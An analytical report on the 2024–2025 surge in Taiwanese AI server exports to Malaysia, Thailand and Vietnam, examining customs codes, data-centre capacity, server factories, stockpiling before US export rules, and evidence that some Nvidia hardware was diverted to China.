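# The 2024–2025 surge in Taiwanese AI server exports to Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam

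## What do Taiwan's trade figures show, and what can they not show?

According to Taiwan's customs service, the island's exports of computer equipment to Malaysia rose from about $1.3 billion in 2023 to $4.9 billion in 2024, then reached $2.7 billion in April 2025 alone. Exports to Thailand and Vietnam also grew, though the figures for those two countries are much patchier. Much of what went to Malaysia was probably AI servers or the boards that go inside them. The United States does not allow the best of that hardware to go to China, so the figures led to an argument over whether Malaysia was installing the machines or passing some of them on.

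An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips, usually eight or more, which its maker sells as a unit to data centres. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the heavy calculation in AI work, and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, puts the price of a recent Nvidia B200 or B300 chip at around $50,000. At that price, the eight in a standard server cost about $400,000, excluding memory, networking and the case. Nvidia's rack-sized systems hold 72 GPUs.

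The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs, and three other Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of the servers. The server makers had spent decades making computers under contract for American brands, so when demand turned to AI they already had the factories, suppliers and customers. They do some of the work outside Taiwan. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by US Federal Reserve economists (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), describes Mexico as largely an assembler for the American market, working in good part with hardware from Taiwan. Taiwan's exports therefore include hardware for assembly elsewhere as well as finished servers, but not every server that a Taiwanese firm builds.

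### The US controls in force

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. In October 2022 it began requiring exporters to get a US government licence before shipping advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened that rule. In April 2025 the Commerce Department extended the controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the earlier limits (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

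The October 2023 rules also reached beyond China. According to *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, they covered Macau and every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These are US lists of countries that raise concerns over national security, missile technology and arms embargoes respectively. The rules also applied to re-exports, which are shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, so they applied to servers shipped from Taiwanese factories with Nvidia chips inside.

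Vietnam was in Group D:1 throughout 2024 and 2025, so advanced chips going there needed a US licence. Malaysia and Thailand were in none of the three groups, and chips going there generally did not need a licence unless they were Chinese-owned. BIS put licence requirements on those two countries only in November 2026, in a rule that WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes as covering five countries. Vietnam is not one of the five, which is consistent with it already needing licences. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) explains that Chinese companies could generally rent chips in Southeast Asia lawfully, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

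The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced in January 2025, would have changed the position of Malaysia and Thailand much sooner. Compliance was due on 15 May. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule as a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips, together with the first export controls on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime.

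In the months when exports to Malaysia grew fastest, a Taiwanese firm could ship Nvidia servers to a Malaysian-owned buyer without a US export licence. The shipments in the trade figures were therefore mostly lawful on their face, whatever happened to the goods later. Because no licence was required, BIS also had no applications listing buyers and chip counts to compare with the customs totals.

### Who noticed the jump

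In spring 2025 a pseudonymous X user, kakashiii111, drew attention to the Malaysian numbers using Taiwanese government data. On 15 April Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips and export policy, posted about them and credited kakashiii111. Heim thought the shipments looked like AI chips and offered two innocent explanations, "a rush before the deadline" of 15 May or processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere. That month Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* discussed Heim's post and added figures from Taiwan's International Trade Administration (ITA).

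In May kakashiii111 posted again, now with April's total. Nenni (2025), in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, copied the text to SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported it, and TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) both drew on TechNews or on the post itself. Most of the coverage therefore goes back to a single count by a single person:

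| Period | Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, as kakashiii111 counted them |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | $817 million |
| 2023 | $1.276 billion |
| 2024 | $4.877 billion |
| January 2025 | $1.12 billion |
| February 2025 | $627 million |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion |
| January–April 2025 | $6.45 billion |

The Financial Times and Bloomberg did not publish this series, although they sometimes get credit for it. In March 2025 the Financial Times interviewed Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, who said that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's best-known figure is for one company, Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents out computing power. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, nearly as much as kakashiii111's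 total for Malaysia in 2024. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different routes, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result, but they suggest that a handful of buyers could substantially change a country's total.

### What the customs codes cover

Customs services file every traded good under an HS code, an international number that becomes more specific with each pair of digits. The first four digits are the heading. Heading 8471 is computers of every kind, from a cheap tablet to a server costing several hundred thousand dollars. Heading 8473 takes in parts for computers. Six digits narrow things down a good deal, and de Soyres and colleagues single out three six-digit codes as the best available measure of AI hardware:

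- 8471.50, processing units, which includes complete servers such as Nvidia's DGX.
- 8471.80, other units of computers, where they place the HGX baseboard, the large circuit board that carries the AI chips inside a server.
- 8473.30, parts and accessories, such as graphics cards.

Even these three include products unrelated to AI and omit some that are related to it. Counting bare GPUs does not help either. The United States has a ten-digit code for them, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far below what TSMC's output for Nvidia would imply, probably because most GPUs cross borders mounted on a card or inside a server.

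The ITA tables that Tom's Hardware used for Malaysia stop at the heading level, so the site warned that it could not tell AI servers from inexpensive notebooks. The warning is fair, but laptops can hardly explain the increase. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under the whole of heading 8471, which includes laptops, rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.874 billion in March 2025. At $1,000 each, the 2025 figure would be nearly 1.9 million laptops in one month, for a country of about 35 million people. Something new and expensive had entered the trade, but data at the heading level cannot show whether it was AI servers, ordinary servers or boards.

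Taiwan's trade with the United States gives a hint, because both countries' records of it are available at six digits. Summed over 2024, the monthly tables in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) show that both countries recorded about $15.9 billion under 8471.50. But Taiwan recorded $31.8 billion under 8471.80 ("other units") and only $6.8 billion under 8473.30 ("parts"), while the United States recorded $6.7 billion and $25.0 billion under those codes. The most likely explanation is that Taiwan records as "other units" goods that the United States records as "parts".

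If Taiwan files its exports to Malaysia the same way, most of the GPU boards would be under 8471.80, within heading 8471. That would explain why Tom's Hardware found only $61 million when it looked for AI chips under 8473 in March 2025. It would also fit Heim's post, which named HS 84718. So a large part of the $1.87 billion may have been boards for factories to build into servers, rather than finished machines for data centres. This is an inference from a different trade route. A six-digit table for Malaysia would test it, and Taiwan's statisticians evidently have such detail, since they supplied it for the United States.

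The same American comparison shows why mirror data, which set the exporter's record of a trade flow against the importer's, need caution. Over 2024 Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion of exports to the United States in the three codes together, while the United States recorded $47.6 billion of imports. Nobody suspects smuggling on that route, yet the gap is 15%, and in January 2024 alone it was nearly half. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a proportionally much larger gap between Malaysia and China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

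### Why the totals and percentages differ

There are two totals for March 2025, $1.87 billion and $1.96 billion. The smaller covers only heading 8471. The larger comes from a post by kakashiii111, who calls the goods GPUs without listing their codes. It cannot cover 8471.80 alone, because that code is part of heading 8471 and should not exceed the heading's total. Adding the $61 million of parts under 8473 raises the smaller figure to $1.93 billion, still slightly below the larger. Either kakashiii111 included another code, or Taiwan revised the month's figure upwards between the two counts.

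The growth rates point to a further code. They look wildly inconsistent until one sets out what each compares:

| Reported rise | Goods counted | Starting month | End month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 366% | Heading 8471 | $402 million, March 2024 | $1.874 billion, March 2025 |
| 55,117% | Heading 8471 | $3.4 million, March 2023 | $1.874 billion, March 2025 |
| 3,400% | kakashiii111's count | about $56 million, March 2023 (implied) | $1.96 billion, March 2025 |

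The 366% and 55,117% figures differ only in their base year, while the 55,117% and 3,400% figures share a base year but count different goods. A 3,400% rise to $1.96 billion implies a base of about $56 million, whereas headings 8471 and 8473 together came to only $30 million in March 2023. Including roughly $50 million of extra goods barely changes a 2025 total, but adding that amount to a base of $3.4 million cuts the percentage by a factor of sixteen. The 55,117% figure is therefore arithmetically correct but close to meaningless. The headline "3,400% in 2025" omits that the comparison is with 2023, which the body of that article states.

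TrendForce gave a fourth figure, which appears to be mistaken: $2.401 billion for heading 8471 in March 2025, up 1,389.7% from $161 million a year earlier. Neither amount matches the March figures in Tom's Hardware. TrendForce was writing on 12 May, when April's data were out, so these are probably April numbers mislabelled as March. If so, the April total for heading 8471 was about $340 million lower than kakashiii111's count, and the choice of codes made a bigger difference that month than in March.

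Comparing Malaysia with the AI boom elsewhere is a better test of how unusual it was. In 2024 world imports under the three AI-related codes grew by about 58%, by the Federal Reserve's monthly figures, and Taiwan's exports to the United States in those codes grew by about 130%. By kakashiii111's count, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia grew by 282%. The counts don't cover identical sets of products, but the difference in growth is too big for that to matter much. In dollars, exports to the United States rose more, by roughly $31 billion compared with $3.6 billion for Malaysia.

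The post also compared exports to Malaysia with Nvidia's sales. It put the exports from February to April 2025, worth $5.33 billion, at around 13% of the $43 billion in revenue that Nvidia was expected to report for the quarter. The correct figure is 12.4%, and even that probably overstates Nvidia's dependence on Malaysia. The customs value includes the servers' other components, the assembler's margin and any machines without Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's revenue includes only what Nvidia charged. Nvidia's accounts can't be used to check the share, because the company reports sales by the customer's billing address, not by where the hardware goes.

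Timing is also weaker evidence of diversion than it seems, because a general boom in demand would have raised exports at the end of 2023 as well. Tom's Hardware observed that exports to Malaysia rose sharply in December 2023, shortly after the October 2023 rules, which fits Chinese demand having moved there. But Taiwan's exports of the same kinds of goods to the United States were climbing too, from $2.2 billion in September 2023 to $3.8 billion in December.

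The main limitation of Taiwan's trade figures is that export declarations record only the first destination. They do not show who used a server or whether it was re-exported from Malaysia. The figures also omit hardware that reached Malaysia from Singapore or the United States. They can therefore overstate how much hardware stayed in Malaysia while understating how much arrived there.

### After April 2025

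The widely quoted series ends in April 2025. Later reports cannot be used to extend it because they give totals for all goods or for Southeast Asia as a whole.

Broader export figures suggest that the growth continued. ING's *Taiwan's trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand* reports that Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia rose 89.6% in 2025, compared with 78% for the United States. DG Trésor, the French treasury, puts the 2024 total for Malaysia at $20 billion, up 31%, so the 2025 total must have been about $38 billion. Computers were plainly a large part of the earlier growth, since exports of all goods rose by a little under $5 billion in 2024 and kakashiii111's count rose by $3.6 billion. It is unclear whether computers made up a similar share of the extra $18 billion in 2025, because Taiwan also sells Malaysia many bare chips for packaging and testing.

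One sign of a pause is that Taiwan's exports in the three AI-related codes to countries other than the United States fell from 14.0% of its GDP in the first quarter of 2025 to 9.4% in the second. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that some goods may have gone to American buyers instead. The drop would also fit a rush to buy before the 15 May deadline. Exports to Malaysia reached a record in April, during that weaker quarter, so either they went against the trend or they were much lower in May and June.

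The 2026 figures are even less detailed. *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (BusinessToday, 2026) gives a 42.2% rise in August exports to ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian countries, almost the same as the 41.0% rise in Taiwan's exports overall. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts data-processing machines at 33.5% of Taiwan's exports from January to August, or about $192 billion, with no breakdown for Malaysia.

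### Thailand and Vietnam

The published reporting contains no usable series for server exports to Vietnam or Thailand, and nobody did for them what kakashiii111 did for Malaysia. The available figures cover all goods. DG Trésor puts Taiwan's 2024 exports at $14 billion to Vietnam, up 22%, and $12 billion to Thailand, up 9%. Taipei Times (2025) reported in July that exports to both had set first-half records, along with those to Singapore, Malaysia and Laos. It credited servers, graphics cards, chips, electronic components and supply chains moving out of China, but did not say how much of the growth was servers.

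The totals set a rough upper limit on how much computer exports to Thailand and Vietnam grew in 2024. Exports to Thailand rose 9% to $12 billion, an increase of about $1 billion across all goods, and the same calculation gives about $2.5 billion for Vietnam. Unless other exports fell substantially, computer exports to each country must have grown by less than the $3.6 billion increase to Malaysia. Even this rough limit can't be worked out for 2025.

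The figures for Vietnam are also harder to interpret than those for Malaysia, because Vietnam exports large amounts of the same goods. In the second quarter of 2025, its exports under the three AI-related codes were worth 9.6% of its GDP, and about a quarter of them went to the United States. A board that Taiwan records as sold to Vietnam may leave the country legally within weeks as part of a finished machine, under a Vietnamese export declaration.

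## How much of the surge can data centres and factories in the region explain?

By the end of 2025 Malaysia probably had enough new data-centre capacity for all the AI servers that Taiwan sent it from January to April that year, but it probably did not have enough in April, when the shipments peaked. Server factories in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could have used some of the hardware, and some buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule's start date in May. These explanations do not require any servers to have gone to China, but Chinese companies were renting servers in Malaysia and so could still use hardware that stayed there.

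### The data-centre boom

Data centre capacity is measured in megawatts (MW), the electrical power a centre can supply to its computers. Johor's capacity grew from 94 MW in 2023 to 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reported in Yaacob (2026), *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*. Singapore contributed to the boom by banning large new data centres from 2019 to 2022. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, also credits Malaysia's cheap electricity, plentiful water and closeness to Singapore's undersea cables.

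Consultancies disagree on how much data centre capacity there is. AMRO uses Knight Frank's count for 2024, while *Malaysia to become one of Asia Pacific's biggest data centre markets* (Nair, 2025) and *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong) give JLL's figures.

| Date | Area | In operation | Under construction | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Johor | 94 MW | – | Cushman & Wakefield |
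| 2024 | Malaysia | 505 MW | 1,313 MW (all future supply) | Knight Frank |
| 2024 | Johor | 397 MW | 899 MW (all future supply) | Knight Frank |
| November 2025 | Malaysia | 835 MW | – | JLL |
| Second half of 2025 | Johor | about 895 MW (implied) | 315 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |
| April 2026 | Johor | 850 MW | 1,800 MW | JLL |
| First half of 2026 | Johor | 1,110 MW | 602 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |
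| First half of 2026 | Malaysia | – | 1,039 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |
| First half of 2026 | Thailand | – | 859 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |

Cushman & Wakefield counts a site as under construction only once work has begun and the operator has announced an opening date. That may be why its Johor figure for 2026 is a third of JLL's. AMRO gives a range of 860 to 1,000 MW for Malaysia as a whole at the end of 2025.

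The customers are American, Chinese and Malaysian companies. Microsoft announced $2.2 billion for three data centres, and Alibaba Cloud opened its third Malaysian site in July 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*. The conglomerate YTL is building a 500 MW campus in Johor (TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*). The law firm Pinsent Masons lists TikTok and Nvidia among the investors in Johor.

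Nearly all the equipment has to be imported. AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value added from building and equipping a data centre stays in Malaysia, mostly in construction. In August 2025 the governor of Malaysia's central bank attributed the country's rising imports mainly to data-centre construction and upgrades, VietnamPlus reported. Consistent with this, imports of capital goods (equipment that businesses buy to use) rose 29% in 2025 to RM214 billion (about $50 billion), according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2026). But the category also includes factory machinery and industrial vehicles, so it is weak evidence about servers in particular.

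Thailand had nearly as much data-centre capacity under construction as Malaysia by mid-2026, but its operating capacity in 2024 and 2025 is poorly documented. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives a JLL figure of nearly 2,000 MW for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia combined in mid-2025. There is little evidence for Vietnam beyond general statements that investment has arrived, such as the one in *The AI boom is lifting economies across Asia* (Ang, 2026).

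### Would the servers have fitted?

Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs for about $4.6 billion, which suggests a price of roughly $34,000 per GPU. At that price, the $6.45 billion of goods that kakashiii111 counted for January to April 2025 would contain at most about 190,000 GPUs.

I say "at most" because the total probably includes things other than AI hardware.

Huang and Lin give $3.4 billion for "AI chips and other processors" in March and April, while kakashiii111 counted $4.7 billion for the same months, so over a quarter of the larger figure may be other goods. The ceiling on the number of GPUs is not strict, because older GPUs, or boards without the rest of the server, would cost less than $34,000 each and push the count up.

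Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that two buildings on a campus in Johor held the equivalent of 34,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2024, on 50 MW of power. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it, so 190,000 GPUs would need about 280 MW. Newer chips draw more power. The campus's later buildings seem to use about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, assuming a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, which would raise the total to about 360 MW.

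By AMRO's figures, Malaysia had 505 MW of data centre capacity in 2024 and added 355–495 MW in 2025. On the lower estimate, the servers imported from January to April would have needed 280 MW, or 57–79% of the capacity added that year. That is a large share for four months of imports, but it is possible. If capacity grew evenly through the year, however, Malaysia added only 120–165 MW in those four months, about half of what the servers needed. Operators could have replaced older machines, but many ordinary data centres lack the cooling for racks of AI servers.

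The comparison shows that Malaysia could have housed these shipments by the end of the year. It does not show that the servers went into the new buildings, which also hold ordinary cloud and storage equipment. Tens of thousands of GPUs could also have been diverted, because the capacity figures are too uncertain to reveal a gap of that size.

The result also depends on what happened after April. If exports had continued at the January–April average of $1.6 billion a month, the year's total would have been about $19 billion. That would buy about 570,000 GPUs, which would need 840 MW, far more than Malaysia added in 2025. So either shipments fell sharply, or much of the hardware was not AI servers, or much of it did not go to Malaysian data centres.

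### Server factories

Factories in Johor were one lawful destination. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn began assembling server racks there in 2023 and added a motherboard line in late 2024. The American company Supermicro started shipping from a new Johor plant by the end of 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce. Both expansions came just before exports from Taiwan surged, which is consistent with many of the goods being boards rather than finished servers. AMRO names both companies as local suppliers of racks to large cloud data centres, so some of the output stays in Malaysia.

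If assembly for export explained much of the surge, Malaysia should have exported large numbers of computers, and to some extent it did. Trading Economics' *Malaysia Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to United States* (2026), which uses UN trade data, lists $4.18 billion of computers and $1.59 billion of parts for 2025. Trading Economics' *United States Imports from Malaysia of Machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers* (2026) lists the same trade as recorded by the United States, with $1.05 billion of computers and $5.42 billion of parts. The two countries evidently classify the goods differently, but their totals are close, at $5.8 billion and $6.5 billion.

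Malaysia sent the United States about as much computer hardware in 2025 as Taiwan sent Malaysia in four months. Not all of it was AI hardware. By comparison, Malaysia recorded $0.89 billion of computer exports to China, according to Trading Economics' *Malaysia Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to China* (2026). Mexico's server assemblers may have been another outlet. Malaysia's exports of all goods to Mexico rose 60% in 2025, to RM30 billion.

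Malaysia's re-exports, which are foreign goods that leave without substantial processing, rose 25% from RM293 billion in 2024 to RM366 billion in 2025, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia. That is an increase of about $17 billion. Exports of Malaysia's own products rose only 2%. In April 2025, the record month for shipments from Taiwan, re-exports were 46% higher than a year earlier, and they then doubled in the year to April 2026, according to KrASIA's *Malaysia, Singapore exports surge on AI boom, defying Middle East shock*.

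This is consistent with servers passing through Malaysia, but the bulletin does not break re-exports down by product or destination, so we cannot tell whether any re-exported servers went to the United States or China. Re-exports also included other goods, and KrASIA suggests that Chinese companies avoiding US tariffs may have contributed to the growth.

Malaysia's import figures show goods from Taiwan rising 33% in 2025, to RM145 billion. That is an increase of about $10 billion, but Taiwan's own figures imply about $18 billion. Some goods may have passed through Malaysian ports without entering the import statistics. A more mundane explanation is that Malaysia records imports by country of origin, so Chinese-made goods shipped from Taiwan would count as Chinese.

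Factories explain more of the surge in Vietnam and Thailand than in Malaysia. In the year to June 2025, the United States imported $24.8 billion of computers from Vietnam and $9.9 billion from Thailand, but only $0.86 billion from Malaysia, according to Export Hunter's *Market Research Report* (2025). For calendar 2025, Opportimes' *Imports of Chinese computers* (2026) gives $33.8 billion for Vietnam and $20.8 billion for Thailand. These figures include laptops, but they are many times larger than the amount by which Taiwan's computer exports to either country could have grown in 2024. Quanta makes AI server motherboards in Thailand, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). Assembly for the American market is therefore the most likely main explanation for both countries, but this is an inference, because the import figures don't separate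 servers from other computers.

### Buying ahead of the US rule

Some buyers were in a hurry. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. He told Huang and Lin he had heard "that we should move fast before the rules tighten up". In April 2025 Malaysia's imports from Taiwan were 101.7% higher than a year earlier, and its capital goods imports were up 114.1%, according to Trading Economics' *Malaysia Imports Hit All-Time High*.

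If buyers had brought purchases forward, imports should have dropped after the Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May. Malaysia's total imports fell from RM128 billion in April to RM126 billion in May and RM113 billion in June, but returned to RM125 billion in July. Those totals include oil and food, so they are weak evidence about server imports.

The figures for Taiwan alone are more useful. Malaysia imported RM10.1 billion of Taiwanese goods in November and RM11.8 billion in December, both below the 2025 monthly average of RM12.1 billion. In January 2026, imports from Taiwan fell 13.6% from a year earlier and capital goods fell 20.7%, according to Trading Economics' *Malaysia Import Growth at 7-Month High*.

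That looks like a partial rush followed by a slowdown rather than a collapse. Buyers had another reason to hurry by July 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the US government was drafting licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand. But stockpiling explains only when the servers arrived. AI chips lose value as newer ones come out, so buyers would have wanted to install or sell them fairly soon.

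### Servers in Malaysia, customers in China

Chinese companies could rent servers in Malaysia and use them from abroad over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. This was generally lawful, although Epoch AI notes that end-use restrictions and sanctions-list checks applied. Chinese demand could therefore raise Taiwan's exports to Malaysia even if no hardware was diverted.

In the best-documented case, a Chinese AI developer rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, Huang and Lin reported. In early March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. Staff had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be difficult once they were abroad.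 The engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian one instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Its engineers had packed all the drives in one suitcase the year before, but this time they split them between four to avoid suspicion at customs. This secrecy does not prove that the rental was illegal, and Huang and Lin note that the layers of intermediaries make it hard to tell whether anyone broke US rules.

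Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether the company had broken any domestic law. Servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia at the time, and the ministry said data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that circumventing export controls was illegal.

At eight GPUs each, the 300 servers would contain 2,400 GPUs worth about $80 million, a little over 1% of what Taiwan sent Malaysia from January to April. A Beijing technology firm also took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company, and the fund that Ooi invested in had found customers in China before buying its servers. It is unclear how much of Malaysia's capacity Chinese companies rented in total. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips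 as unknown even at the Nusajaya campus, which had grown to 473 MW by October 2026.

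## What evidence is there that servers went on to China?

Some Nvidia servers almost certainly went on to China through Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, and they were probably worth billions of dollars. The evidence consists of criminal charges, press reports and a gap in trade data, rather than convictions. Most of the reporting concerns Malaysia, but the largest criminal case involves a company that is reportedly Thai. The only evidence for Vietnam is records of small shipments.

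### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

The most direct statistical test is by Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI, who compared China's import records with Malaysia's export records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but $3.2 billion of that is missing from Malaysia's records.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes, so a Chinese importer has little reason to hide a server from Chinese customs. The seller in Malaysia may have reason to keep it out of the export records. But legitimate trade can also produce gaps, and Juniewicz claims only that the data are "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

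Some innocent causes are too small to matter much. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which add a few per cent. Goods that leave one country in December may arrive in January, but over two years that affects only shipments at the start and end of the period.

Differences in classification could explain more of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for computers. Malaysian and American records of their trade in 2025 roughly agreed on the total but not on the split between computers and parts, so a large gap in one category can arise without smuggling. But Malaysia's figure for computers was higher than America's, whereas in its trade with China it is lower than China's. For classification to explain the Chinese gap, Malaysian exporters would have to file goods for China as parts while filing similar goods for America as computers.

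A bigger problem is that China, like Malaysia, normally records imports by country of origin, while export records list only the first destination. Suppose a factory in Johor sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells it in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, which keeps its own trade statistics, and China records an import from Malaysia. Nobody has misdeclared anything, and the sale is lawful if the server contains no restricted chips.

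The H20 was unrestricted until April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth before the ban. If Malaysian factories had built less than a fifth of those chips into servers and sold them through Hong Kong, those sales alone would account for the gap. This calculation only illustrates the scale and is not evidence that they did so.

The same recording practice can also hide diversion. If Quanta built a server in Taiwan and a broker merely moved it through Malaysia, China's statistics should list it as Taiwanese. The true value of what went through Malaysia could therefore be higher or lower than $3.2 billion. That figure is an inference, and by itself it would not show that any restricted chips reached China.

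Taiwan sent Malaysia $11.3 billion of computer hardware between January 2024 and April 2025, by kakashiii111's count. The gap equals 28% of that, but it also covers the last eight months of 2025. If Taiwan's exports had continued at their early-2025 pace, the two-year total would have been about $24 billion, and the gap would have been 13% of it. So even if the whole gap was smuggled Taiwanese hardware, it would account for less than half of what Taiwan sent to Malaysia.

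The gap may also overstate the quantity of hardware. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers declared those resale prices, $3.2 billion would buy hardware that cost $1.6–2.1 billion new.

### Malaysia

In the biggest Malaysian case, Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 GPUs imported by Megaspeed, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI values the other 50,000 at about $1.7 billion and thinks most were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

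GPUs missing from a count may not be in China, since Megaspeed could have had some in storage or in transit, or lawfully sold some to another company. Epoch AI says that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall in Malaysia, and Epoch AI's own model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The diversion is therefore an inference from reported figures, although the US government took the risk seriously enough to blacklist the company in November 2026.

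C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that researches illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Chips for a Chinese-owned company needed a US licence even in Malaysia, so if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, its imports could have broken the rules without any of the GPUs leaving the country.

It is also unclear how much of Megaspeed's hardware came from Taiwan. Epoch AI says reporting points to Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. But Reuters reviewed shipping records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte.

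The clearest link between a Taiwanese factory and China involves only one system, made by Gigabyte and containing 72 Blackwell chips. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the system was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed. Bloomberg had found the chips' serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

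Gigabyte has thus confirmed that the system went from Taiwan to Malaysia. The evidence that it went on to Shanghai is a press report based on documents. Gigabyte could not explain how the system had reached Shanghai and said the system did not belong there. It did not name the customer and declined to say whether it supplied Megaspeed. It said it required written assurances against diversion and would stop shipments if the customer had broken their agreement. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025, before Gigabyte made the shipments.

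At $50,000 each, the 72 chips would cost $3.6 million, but the same site may hold much more equipment. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million in AI computing equipment to raise finance. According to the records, much of it was in that data centre. How much of this equipment came through Malaysia is unclear.

In April 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro servers through local resellers. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the rules tightened, in which case the sales may not have broken them. The shipments in the 2026 report came two years after the rules tightened, so the same doubt doesn't apply.

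Singaporean prosecutors have charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Taipei Times reported that the men allegedly misled Dell and Super Micro about who would use the machines, which were then shipped to Malaysia. Singaporean authorities said the servers might contain restricted Nvidia chips. According to a Financial Times report cited by Pinsent Masons, the case relates to suspected sales to China through Malaysia.

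The men are charged with deceiving their suppliers, so a conviction would not establish where the servers went after Malaysia. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes two entries, of $140 million and $250 million, that add up to the same $390 million and are presumably this case. Epoch AI puts them at about 15,600 H100s. The servers went to Malaysia from Singapore, so Taiwan's figures for exports to Malaysia would not include them.

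Megaspeed's 50,000 GPUs and the Singapore servers are together worth about $2.1 billion at manufacturers' prices. That is close to the trade gap after allowing for resale markups, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that both figures include the same machines.

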